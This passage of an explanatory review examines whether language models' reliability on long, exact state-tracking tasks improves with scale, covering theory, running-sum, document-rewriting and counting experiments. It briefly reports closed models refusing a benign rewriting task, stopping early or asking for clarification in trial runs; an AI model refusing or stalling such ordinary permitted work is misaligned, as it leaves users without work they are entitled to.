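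A checker also cannot rely on a skill that the model never learned. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) agree that software which verifies and backtracks could get around compounding errors, but they identify a separate problem in training. They taught models to find the way to a goal in a graph with several paths leading out from a centre. During training, the model is given the correct path so far when it predicts the next point. After the first turn, it only has to follow the one available edge, so it gets little practice at looking ahead to choose that turn. The models failed even on new examples of the kind they had trained on. Training them to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings, so the limit belongs to one training method, not to generating text one token at a time.

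### How much state one pass can update

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can gather information from earlier positions and pass the result up to the next layer. Within one pass through the stack, information never returns to a lower layer. A model that has to answer immediately can therefore carry out only a fixed number of steps that each depend on the one before, however long the input.

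In one example problem, a model is given five cups in a row and a list of swaps, and must find the final order. Each swap acts on the arrangement left by the previous one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that, under a standard conjecture, no fixed transformer can solve such problems in a single pass for lists of every length. A single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that constant-depth circuits can handle, and computer scientists believe that tracking the cups is outside this class.

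Adding a long list of numbers is in TC⁰. The total doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, and TC⁰ circuits can add the whole list in a fixed number of layers. The limit on what a model can compute in one pass therefore doesn't explain why models lose track of a running total.

Written reasoning lifts the limit because the model can write down the arrangement after each swap and read it back on the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how many written steps this takes:

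- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can track any system with a fixed set of possible states, including the cups.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result for the cups with tighter limits on numerical precision.

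The negative results assume a model that stays the same size while its input grows without limit, and whose internal numbers gain digits only slowly. They also depend on the unproved conjecture. The positive results use somewhat idealized transformers and prove only that suitable parameters exist, which training may not find. Each written step can also be wrong, so the step-horizon formula still applies to a model that gets around the limit on layers by writing out steps.

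A model that cannot solve every case might still solve most of them, so *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies average accuracy. It argues that on a version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers, a model without written steps does no better than a one-in-60 guess once the list is long enough. Consistent with this, small transformers trained for the study failed on long lists without written steps but solved every length tested with them.

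When the same team erased the reasoning that open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had written for mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is good evidence that these models use what they write. It doesn't prove that the problems can't be solved in one pass, because training put little pressure on the models to learn to answer without written reasoning.

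### Whether more parameters help

More parameters help with the cups mainly if they come as more layers. A model doesn't have to apply the swaps one by one. It can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, doubling the number covered in each round. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that four layers per doubling are enough, plus a few extra. They put the reachable length at 107 updates for 32 layers and about 440,000 for 80. (Counting only complete rounds, their construction gives 64 and 262,144, which doesn't change the point.)

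They also trained small transformers on a version of the cups problem and recorded the longest list on which accuracy stayed at 95% or more. According to their fitted curves, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 (the number of values that represent each token) can track about 23 updates. Quadrupling the layers raises this to about 310. Doubling the width, which also roughly quadruples the parameters in the layers, raises it only to about 30. Parameter count can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model tracks state, even when scale is one cause of that ability.

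Width matters more for counting. In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) study whether transformers can count how often a given token occurs in a text. If the width is at least the number of different tokens in the vocabulary, each token can have its own direction in the model's internal space, and a single layer can then count all of them exactly.

When the vocabulary is larger than the model's width, and in real models it is usually much larger, the directions overlap and the tallies interfere. Another method still works in one layer, but it needs a component that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Yehudai and colleagues also prove that a deeper model of fixed width must make large errors on some long texts unless its internal weights grow. Extra parameters raise the limit, but handing the count to a computer program, as the paper recommends,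 avoids it.

### A ceiling that no scale can exceed

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, argues that every task has a maximum reliability for models of any size. It defines the ceiling as

*R\* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)*

where *X* is the input, *Y* is the right output, *H(Y)* is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and *I(X; Y)* is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. The main premise is that a model has only the input to go on. Its answer then can't contain more information about the right output than the input does.

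Suppose a customer asks for a refund in "my usual currency". The message specifies one of four equally likely amounts, but the currency could be any of four, also equally likely. There are 16 possible refunds, or 4 bits of uncertainty, and the message removes 2 bits, so the ceiling *R\** is 0.5. *R\** is a share of information, not an accuracy rate. Even a perfect model has to guess the currency and will be right only a quarter of the time. Looking up the currency in the customer's record would raise *R\** to 1.

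The argument is sound but applies to few of the tasks in dispute. Majumdar assigns a ceiling of 1 to arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code. He holds that more context could in principle raise the ceiling to 1 for factual questions, ambiguous programming requests and medical diagnosis. The ceiling stays below 1 only for tasks such as creative writing, because the right output depends on taste. Even for those tasks, *R\** measures how well a model could match one particular target, and a story can differ from that target and still be good.

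He also says that missing world knowledge lowers the ceiling on factual questions. But if a clear question has one fixed answer, a model can store that answer in its parameters, and larger models can store more answers.

The paper also covers long outputs, but its proof there has a gap. Majumdar assumes that the error rate at each step is *at most* ε and concludes that the chance of failure over *L* steps is at least 1 − *e*^(−ε*L*). This doesn't follow, because a model that makes no errors meets the assumption and never fails. The proof needs to assume that the error rate is *at least* ε and that errors are never corrected, which makes it the same as LeCun's argument. Majumdar accepts that checking each step slows the decline in the chance of success, especially in code, where a checker can often catch an error locally.

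## Experiments that vary model size and task length

The step-horizon formula takes step accuracy as given and doesn't explain what determines it. Researchers can investigate this by giving models of several sizes the same simple task and making it longer. Sinha and colleagues used a running sum, and a team at NVIDIA used long documents that a model has to rewrite line by line. In both studies, models that mostly succeeded when the task was short failed when it was long, but the studies suggest different answers about how much size helps.

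### A running sum with nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues gave each model the knowledge and the plan it needed, so that the test would measure neither. The knowledge was a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan came as one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number, add it to the total and reply with only the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word was "doubt", worth −64, the correct reply was −7.

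The team tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They ran each model 100 times without letting it write out its reasoning. All except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains from size didn't seem to be shrinking, although the team didn't fit a scaling law because they had tested so few sizes. Even the best model, Qwen3 32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same at every step, that accuracy would be at most about 95.5%.

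This is good evidence for the weak scale view and counts directly against the strong coherence view. The larger models' advantage can't have come from more knowledge or better planning.

In follow-up tests, the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. This suggests that the models could do the arithmetic but had trouble keeping a total while doing something else.

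Part of the size effect could come from formatting errors, which smaller models made more often. Qwen3 8B in particular tended to write out calculations such as "39 + 51 = 90" instead of just the total, which counted as an error. For most models, though, only around a tenth of answers had formatting problems, too few to explain most of the failures.

Another possibility is that a large model contains several internal routes to the same answer, so that their errors partly cancel. To imitate this, the team had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took a majority vote. Voting helped only slightly, and the model still did not match a larger one.

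### Planting errors in the history

The models' step accuracy also fell as the runs went on. Earlier wrong totals don't lower this measure by themselves, so the drop could have come from the longer context or from the model's own mistakes accumulating in it. Both happen together in an ordinary run, so Sinha and colleagues separated them by rewriting the history.

They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. If accuracy falls as the share of errors rises while the length stays the same, the errors must be the cause.

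Accuracy fell both as the task got longer and as the history contained more errors, but larger model size helped only with the first effect. With an error-free history, larger models did better at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B) were almost perfect. The second effect, called self-conditioning, appeared even in these three models, and their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

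Sinha and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to produce a likely continuation. After a long record of wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. The same ability lets a model pick up a pattern from a few good examples, and larger models are better at it, which could explain why size offers no protection. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It planted errors in the reasoning that models write while tracking a series of swaps, and concludes that larger models follow their written steps more. This helps when the steps are right but becomes a liability when they contain errors.

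If a model's own mistakes mislead it, hiding them should help. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only the most recent turns of a running-sum task, it stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows helped more. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found the opposite on other synthetic tasks, such as keeping several account balances. With the number of operations unchanged, success fell faster when the models saw a shortened history. The difference may come from the tasks, since the next step in a running sum needs only the latest total from the history. Mittal suggests that in his tasks, shortening the history removed earlier reasoning that the models were relying on.

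The planted-error experiment is also simpler than real work because a running sum exists only in the conversation, so correcting the record corrects the state. An agent's mistake may also have changed a file or a database. Leaving the mistake in the record can mislead a model, but it also gives the model evidence that something needs fixing. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and edited the history to show them saving the right one. The models that took over got 44% of the next few values right, compared with 50% when the mistake was left visible.

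Something like self-conditioning probably occurs in agents. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the agent had got stuck repeating or building on its own mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They warn that it's often a matter of opinion whether a step in such tasks is correct, so these shares are rough.

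### How far reasoning removes the problem

When Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' reasoning, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Since size alone had not removed the effect, this result counts against the strong scale view. But size still mattered, because larger models lasted longer than smaller ones with reasoning on and ten words in each turn.

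Gemma 3 models, which aren't reasoning models, continued to self-condition even when told to think step by step, so writing out steps was not enough by itself. Asking models to check their previous total before continuing helped Gemma 3 at the start of a run, but the extra text filled the context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from these checks and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

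Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the Qwen3 result. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, which may weaken the model's tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the model's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. When the team read the reasoning, they found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers at all. The result is therefore less general than it looks, because the models weren't using the answers that could have misled them.

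In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a reasoning model does have to look at the errors. They gave 11 reasoning models difficult problems with one or two wrong solutions, and told the models to check each solution before writing their own. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No earlier solution shown | One wrong solution shown |
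|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 51 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61 | 47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41 | 27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52 | 36 |
| Nemotron 7B | 62 | 49 |
| Nemotron 32B | 76 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 |

The Qwen3 models that ignored wrong totals in a running sum lost about 15 points here, so reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from errors in its context. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. Larger size helped a great deal in the GPT-OSS pair but not at all in the Qwen3 and Nemotron pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only two or three points on average, but they differ from the other models in far more than size, and Gemini 3 Pro nearly always solves these problems, which left little room for a large effect.

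*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses in leading models that did little or no reasoning. When the conversation contained a wrong answer, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and the study capped Gemini's reasoning at 2,048 tokens. Training smaller models on conversations with planted mistakes reduced the losses considerably, so they aren't a fixed property of language models.

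Reasoning introduces its own faults, and only some of them become rarer as models grow. *ARBOR* (2026) classified the faults in the written reasoning of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters as they worked on the same problems. Repeating an earlier derivation became rarer between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but not between 8 and 32 billion. Giving up too early on a line of thought did not become rarer with size, and neither did faults in which a model commits to or rejects a whole line of reasoning. The latter faults include the ones that *ARBOR* associates with wrong answers.

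### How many steps fit in one turn

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while giving the right total at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could not process more than six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, could process more than 100. A change in training and test-time compute therefore raised this limit far more than hundreds of billions of parameters did on their own.

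The results for leading reasoning models are from 2025. The last column of the table shows the error rates these results imply if errors are independent and the model never corrects one.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

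GPT-5's lead is large, but all four models would have scored above 99.8% on a test of single additions. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the difference comes from model size. The team ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times to save money, so the exact step counts are uncertain.

A long list of additions can in principle be done in parallel, so the team repeated the test by having the models multiply a chain of two-by-two matrices, which is harder to shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it the models could multiply substantially longer chains.

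Even on one task, a model has no single step horizon, because the horizon also depends on how the work is divided into turns. When the total number of additions stayed the same, Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns than with fewer large ones, whereas Gemma 3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns.

Few later experiments have repeated the running sum itself. The blog post *AI Hedonic Treadmill* (2025) describes an informal rerun of the original code over 500 steps with reasoning on. GLM-4 32B got 93% fully correct, while versions of the much larger Qwen3 235B got between about 42% and 70%. These results are weak evidence, because the models were chosen mainly for their low price and the post mentions a suspected technical fault in one of the runs.

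Better evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could follow chains of equivalences, such as A equals B and B equals C. Models without reasoning failed as the chains grew longer. The better reasoning models had error rates below 1%, but these still rose with chain length.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. At that length, the leading models were nearly perfect at finding a fact in the text. But when they had to track balls under swapped cups, coins moved between piles or orders in a market, they often did no better than a simple guessing strategy.

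Yen and colleagues obtained this result after telling the models not to use code and allowing them about 16,000 tokens for reasoning, far too few to write down the state after every update in such a long input. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof guarantees success at the cups only when the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. Models often ran out of tokens, and many open-weight reasoning models scored below their own base models. Test-time compute helps with state tracking only if there is enough of it for the length of the task.

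### Rewriting long documents

Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, looked at a different kind of long work. Their models had to read a document and write out a transformed version, record by record, without skipping anything. There were four kinds of task:

- **Arithmetic:** work out a short sum on each line.
- **Sorting:** put the identifiers on each line in order.
- **Lookup:** replace codes with the words they stand for.
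- **Tables:** rearrange a table's rows and columns, or replace the codes in its cells.

For the first three, the lines were numbered in order, numbered but shuffled, or unnumbered. The records also varied in difficulty, and the documents varied in length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of input and output combined. Seven open-weight models each completed all 1,440 documents, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

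Most of these records don't depend on earlier answers. A wrong sum on line 40 doesn't change the correct answer on line 41, whereas it would in a running total. The model mainly has to keep track of its place in the document, so the test measures something between state tracking and staying on task.

On average, accuracy fell by 62.8% in relative terms between the shortest and longest documents. The accuracy of the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 0.909 to 0.554. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. On the longest documents, the same model got 96% of arithmetic records right but only 26% of records in tables.

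Many of the errors seem to occur because models lose track of which line they are on. When the team removed the line numbers, accuracy fell by 64% on sorting and 66% on lookup at the longest setting, but by only 16% on arithmetic. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because without line numbers a single skipped line puts all the following lines out of position. But in the sorting task, models kept sorting correctly long after they had started sorting the wrong lists.

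| Model | Average accuracy at 128,000 tokens | Documents with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.554 | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.441 | 11 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.411 | 2 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.138 | 0 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 0.036 | 0 of 240 |

The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored only 0.030 higher than the 35-billion-parameter one. Both scored far higher than Nemotron 3 Super, which is about as large as the 122-billion-parameter model. Willette and colleagues conclude that neither a model's scale nor its supported context length guarantees reliable completion.

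### Where the two studies disagree about size

Sinha and colleagues found large gains from size, and Willette and colleagues found a very small one. Much of this difference comes from what they measured. Small changes in the error rate affect a step horizon much more than they affect an average over thousands of records. The count of documents with no errors is closer to what Sinha and colleagues measured, and the larger Qwen3.5 model produced 11 such documents while the smaller one produced 2. These counts are small, but they suggest that someone who needs precision would notice the difference in size much more than the averages imply, though they would still have to repair 95% of the larger model's documents.

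The experiments also compare different types of models over different size ranges. The Qwen3 models in the running sum span an eightfold range. The two Qwen3.5 models differ in size by a factor of 3.5, and both are *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (about 3 billion in the smaller model and 10 billion in the larger). One pair of models can't establish a trend. The study's other pair, from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, doesn't help to compare precision either, because neither the 30-billion nor the 120-billion-parameter model completed a single long document without errors.

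Models in the same family can also differ in ways other than size. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* reports that all the Qwen3 models it tested were trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, and that Google trained larger Gemma 3 models on more text than smaller ones. The Gemma 3 results are therefore better evidence about scale, which includes data, than about parameter count alone. Later training can also differ between sizes, and nobody outside the companies can hold it constant.

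Both studies use synthetic tasks, which can be marked exactly but leave out most of what agents do. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. *Staying on Task* involves no planning or tools and gives models no chance to recover from a mistake. It also has no results for closed models, which often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification in trial runs. Those are also failures to finish, but they may have more to do with how developers trained the models to behave than with what the models can track.

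Mittal's study covers a much wider range of sizes, with six open models from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters and three commercial ones, most of them several generations old. Across the open models, step accuracy correlated only weakly with the logarithm of the parameter count (0.36). But larger models did much better than smaller ones from the same developer on a task in which an agent had to follow a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect each link. When the chain had eight links, Qwen2.5 succeeded 13% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 87% with 72 billion. Llama succeeded 7% of the time with 8 billion and 67% with 70 billion, although the two Llama models come from slightly different releases.

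Size can thus strongly affect coherence within a model family while predicting it poorly across developers. At 16 links, however, the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models did no better than the smaller ones, and no model succeeded more than a third of the time.

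## Counting tests and what they show about exact state

A running sum adds a different number at each step, so a model that loses its place can use those numbers to look for it. Counting a list of identical symbols adds one each time, and nothing in the text distinguishes the fortieth symbol from the forty-first. In May 2026, Dai and Fan of Stanford University's electrical engineering department used such lists in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* to find out how much exact state a model can carry when the task needs no knowledge or planning. Their study is the most direct test of the claim that benchmark scores miss this ability. They have since revised it, and the newer results weaken several of the original conclusions.

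### Two ways to measure a counting limit

The original test asked how many times a symbol occurs in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a" and told the model to reply with a single whole number. Dai and Fan tested 126 model variants, with tools switched off, in these steps:

1. Start at a length of 32 and draw 16 random lengths within 20% of it.
2. Show the model a sequence of each length, divide the size of each error by 32, and average the results.
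3. If the average is below 5%, double the length and repeat.
4. After a failure, test lengths between the longest pass and the shortest failure to narrow down the limit.

Varying the lengths makes it hard to pass by guessing. A model that used only the rough length and always gave the best fixed guess would be off by about 10% on average. The study's supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, puts such a model's chance of passing a level at about 0.025%.

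But the 5% allowance means the test doesn't measure precision. At a length of 2,000, a model could get every answer wrong by 90 and still pass. Rare large errors also count heavily, because one answer off by 80% of the length makes the model fail the whole level even if the other 15 are perfect.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, their revised study, count only exact answers. They tested 205 models on every length in turn, starting from 1, and define *counting capacity* as the length at which exact answers stop being the majority. To locate it, they take a record of *n* answers, consider every possible cut *k*, and calculate how well the record fits one accuracy rate before the cut and another after it:

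*ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)*

Here *c₁* and *c₂* are the numbers of exact answers before and after the cut, and *p₁* and *p₂* are the corresponding shares. The capacity is the cut with the highest *ℓ*, provided *p₁* is above one half and *p₂* is below it. An isolated slip barely affects the result, which is important because in 284 of the 296 measurements (the team ran some models with reasoning both on and off), the model gave exact answers again after its first mistake.

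### How far models can count

Yehudai and colleagues' theorems on counting don't predict where a deployed model will lose count, so that has to be measured. Every model whose limit the revised test could establish lost count, at a median of 50 symbols. If a model has results both with and without reasoning, the table gives the higher one.

| Model | Limit in May, with 5% allowance | Limit for exact answers |
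|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,536 | 620 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 133 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 179 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 317 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 101 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 54 |

Claude Opus 4's original figure falls by more than two thirds when answers must be exact. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the stricter test, possibly because a few wild guesses had lowered its result in May. Small differences in the table mean little, since two runs of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%.

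Newer models often count no further than older ones. The median counting limit rose from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four of them) to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window grew from about 12,000 tokens to a million.

Larger models do tend to count further. Among 103 models with public parameter counts, Dai and Fan found a rank correlation of 0.69 between total parameters and counting capacity, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. The number of parameters a model uses for each token mattered much less. In their catalogue, the limit for Qwen3.5 models with reasoning off rose from 35 with 9 billion parameters to 40 with 27 billion, 51 with 122 billion and 72 with 397 billion, so doubling the limit took roughly 40 times more parameters.

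This supports the weak scale view, but the gain is slow, and size doesn't reliably predict how far models from different developers can count. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters but doesn't count as far as the largest Qwen3.5 model. DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion and loses count at 12 with reasoning off.

### How counting fails

If a model had a small, constant chance of losing count at each symbol, its accuracy would decline gradually. By the step-horizon formula, a model with 50% success at 100 symbols should have 80% success at 32 and 20% at 232. When Dai and Fan repeated the test on ten models, accuracy fell far more abruptly, typically dropping from 80% to 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the model's counting limit. For Claude Fable 5, this drop happened between 313 and 345 symbols. This suggests that the models reach a limit on how much they can count, and that small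 independent errors are not the main cause of failure.

Beyond the limit, models often answer with round numbers. In the May experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began answering 500, 1,000 or 2,000 even when the true count was far from these. Dai and Fan concluded that exact counting collapses into guessing, but their later results show that part of the count can remain correct. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond the limit, and it usually got the last digit right. Asking for the answer in words didn't remove the pattern, so the mistake doesn't come from writing out the final number, though it could still come from the reasoning before it.

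The limit also depends on punctuation. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the symbols but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A model that had learned a general rule of adding one for each item would not be so sensitive to the separator. Still, across 16 models and 11 ways of writing the list, the models stayed in roughly the same order, and differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation in the logarithm of the limit. The test can therefore rank models whose limits are far apart, even though no single number describes how far a model can count.

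### Why written reasoning doesn't help much

Written reasoning helps models a great deal with running sums, but much less with counting identical symbols. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change of zero in how many symbols they could count, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. A few models changed a lot, such as DeepSeek V3.2, which went from 12 symbols to at least 70. Sixteen of the reasoning models ran out of tokens before they lost count, but giving them four times as many tokens raised the median gain across all pairs by only one symbol.

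Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can connect it to a place in the text. A model adding up word values can write down the total after "doubt" and find "doubt" again in the list. But if it writes "40" after reading forty identical letters, it can't match the note to a particular letter.

The control experiments fit this explanation well. Claude Sonnet 5, which loses count at 89, kept a correct running total through 320 updates, the most tested. It also followed chains of about 300 links, in which each word pointed to another. Both tasks are just as long and also need exact state, so the counting limit is not a general limit on exact state.

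The written reasoning was often of little use. In 434 of the 697 wrong counts that Dai and Fan examined, the answer didn't follow from the model's written reasoning. Models often wrote a numbered copy of the list and counted that instead, but many of these copies stopped at a round number or ran past the end of the original.

### Counting while doing something else

In a further experiment in May, the team had GPT-5.4 mini count between 32 and 96 symbols while it answered a reasoning, coding or mathematics question. This increased its counting errors more than adding an equal length of irrelevant code to the prompt did. Keeping a second count interfered less than the reasoning and coding questions did. Dai and Fan took these results as evidence that complex problems use up the same limited internal resource as counting.

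A similar experiment on other models gave weaker evidence. In single runs, applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to lower the counting limit by 28% in Claude Sonnet 5 and 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash, but both effects disappeared over five runs each. Following a chain of words reliably lowered Claude Sonnet 5's limit by a third. A grid puzzle lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit by 19%, but this was not clearly more than the effect of adding text of the same length. These results show that another task can interfere with counting, but a shared resource is only one possible cause.

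### What happens inside the models

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes a text. Dai and Fan first studied them in Gemma 3 27B, which counts correctly up to 26 symbols. They found a weighted sum of the activations, called a direction, that increased linearly with the true count. This relationship broke down once the model began to make mistakes. They concluded that the model had lost the count, rather than just failing to report it.

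To find out where the model uses this information, they gave it ten symbols and replaced some of its activations with those from runs with 1 to 26 symbols. When they replaced the activations of the symbols at layer 31, about halfway through the model, its answer followed the other run's count closely over much of the range. Replacing only the activations at the last position before the answer had no effect until the late layers. This suggests that Gemma builds up the count across the list in its middle layers and moves it to the last position in its late layers.

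However, the direction is only part of the mechanism. Dai and Fan took sequences that the model had failed to count and moved its activations along the direction to where the correct count should lie. This corrected none of 40 failures.

The revised study covers six other open-weight models and finds that they retain some information about the count beyond the limit. Their early layers still held a weakened signal that rose with the true count, while in the last layer the signal fell as the count rose. None of the examined layers held the exact number.

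Research on shorter counts has found clearer cases of models giving the wrong count when their activations contain the right one. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 32B on lists of up to 15 different words. A simple formula applied to the model's activations gave the right length at least 85% of the time at every length except one, where its accuracy was 75%. Yet at some odd lengths the model's own answers were almost never right. *RepProbe* (2026) describes a similar gap in models that count repeated actions in videos.

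Better training might fix some of these failures without a larger model, since the information is already there. But researchers fit such formulas using the right answers, so a formula can pick up information that the model never learned to use.

### Do benchmarks miss this ability?

The table shows rank correlations between counting capacity and three other measures of ability.

| Measure | What it tests | May study | Revised study |
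|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| METR time horizon | Length of task a model can complete | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In May, Dai and Fan wrote that conventional leaderboards are "largely blind" to this kind of reliability. That claim now looks too strong for GPQA Diamond, although they attribute its higher correlation to general capability. The low correlation for SWE-bench Verified supports the modest coherence view, because a good coding score is a poor predictor of how far a model can count. But it is also a problem for the strong coherence view, because it means a model can repair software well while counting badly.

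The correlation with time horizons is the most interesting because exact state should matter most in long tasks. Across 24 models, it remained at 0.74 after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability using Epoch AI's index. Screening 66 benchmarks made a chance finding more likely, but the correlation held after a strict correction for this. Adding counting capacity to the index did not clearly improve predictions of time horizons for models from a developer left out of the calculation.

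One exception is that the time horizon rose from 100 minutes for Claude Opus 4 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, while the counting limit stayed near 600. Something other than counting must have produced that improvement.

The ARC-AGI-2 result is harder to interpret. The benchmark's puzzles require a model to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new grid. In May, the overall correlation between scores and counting capacity was only 0.41, but that figure combined two groups of models. Models released before the benchmark scored poorly however far they could count. Among models released afterwards, scores rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the counting limit.

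Dai and Fan argued that the older models were unfamiliar with the puzzle format, while the newer ones knew it but were limited by their ability to maintain state. Supporters of the coherence view could conclude that this ability determines the score once a model understands the task, but those who favor scale could reply that larger and better-trained models improve at both counting and puzzles, so neither improvement need cause the other.

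The revised results fit the reply better. The correlation with ARC-AGI-2 is only 0.29 after adjusting for general capability. The counting limit fell from 622 to 133 between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 while the ARC-AGI-2 score rose, and from 73 to 54 between Kimi K2.5 and K3 while the score more than quadrupled, so a low counting limit evidently doesn't prevent a high score. Dai and Fan now suggest that familiarity with a format and the capacity to maintain state may be separate abilities, though they acknowledge that release dates can't isolate familiarity from everything else that changed.

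### How much counting matters for other work

The models were tested without tools. With tools, a model that counts badly can write a one-line program that counts perfectly, so its counting limit needn't limit an agent. This works only if the program reads the original text. When Dai and Fan told two models to copy the sequence into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied it exactly only up to 420 symbols and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Beyond those lengths, a program would have counted the wrong list.

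The test can also be criticized for demanding a single number, which stops models without reasoning from counting in writing, as they might in ordinary use. Some models ignored this instruction, and in the revised study 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies were not a single number. Some of those replies were blank, but Claude models also sometimes counted step by step. Later Claude models could therefore have scored lower partly because they followed the instruction more closely. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Claude Opus 4.1 broke the format in only 5% of replies and still reached 580.

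The most serious objection is that hardly any real task involves hundreds of identical items. Dai and Fan tried two tasks with more variety. For one, in May, they asked eight OpenAI models to count records in which a code matched the innermost item of a nested list. GPT-5.4 reached 416 matches, but the other seven failed at the starting level of 32, including GPT-5.4 mini, which had counted 144 identical symbols. Counting can therefore be hard even when the items differ.

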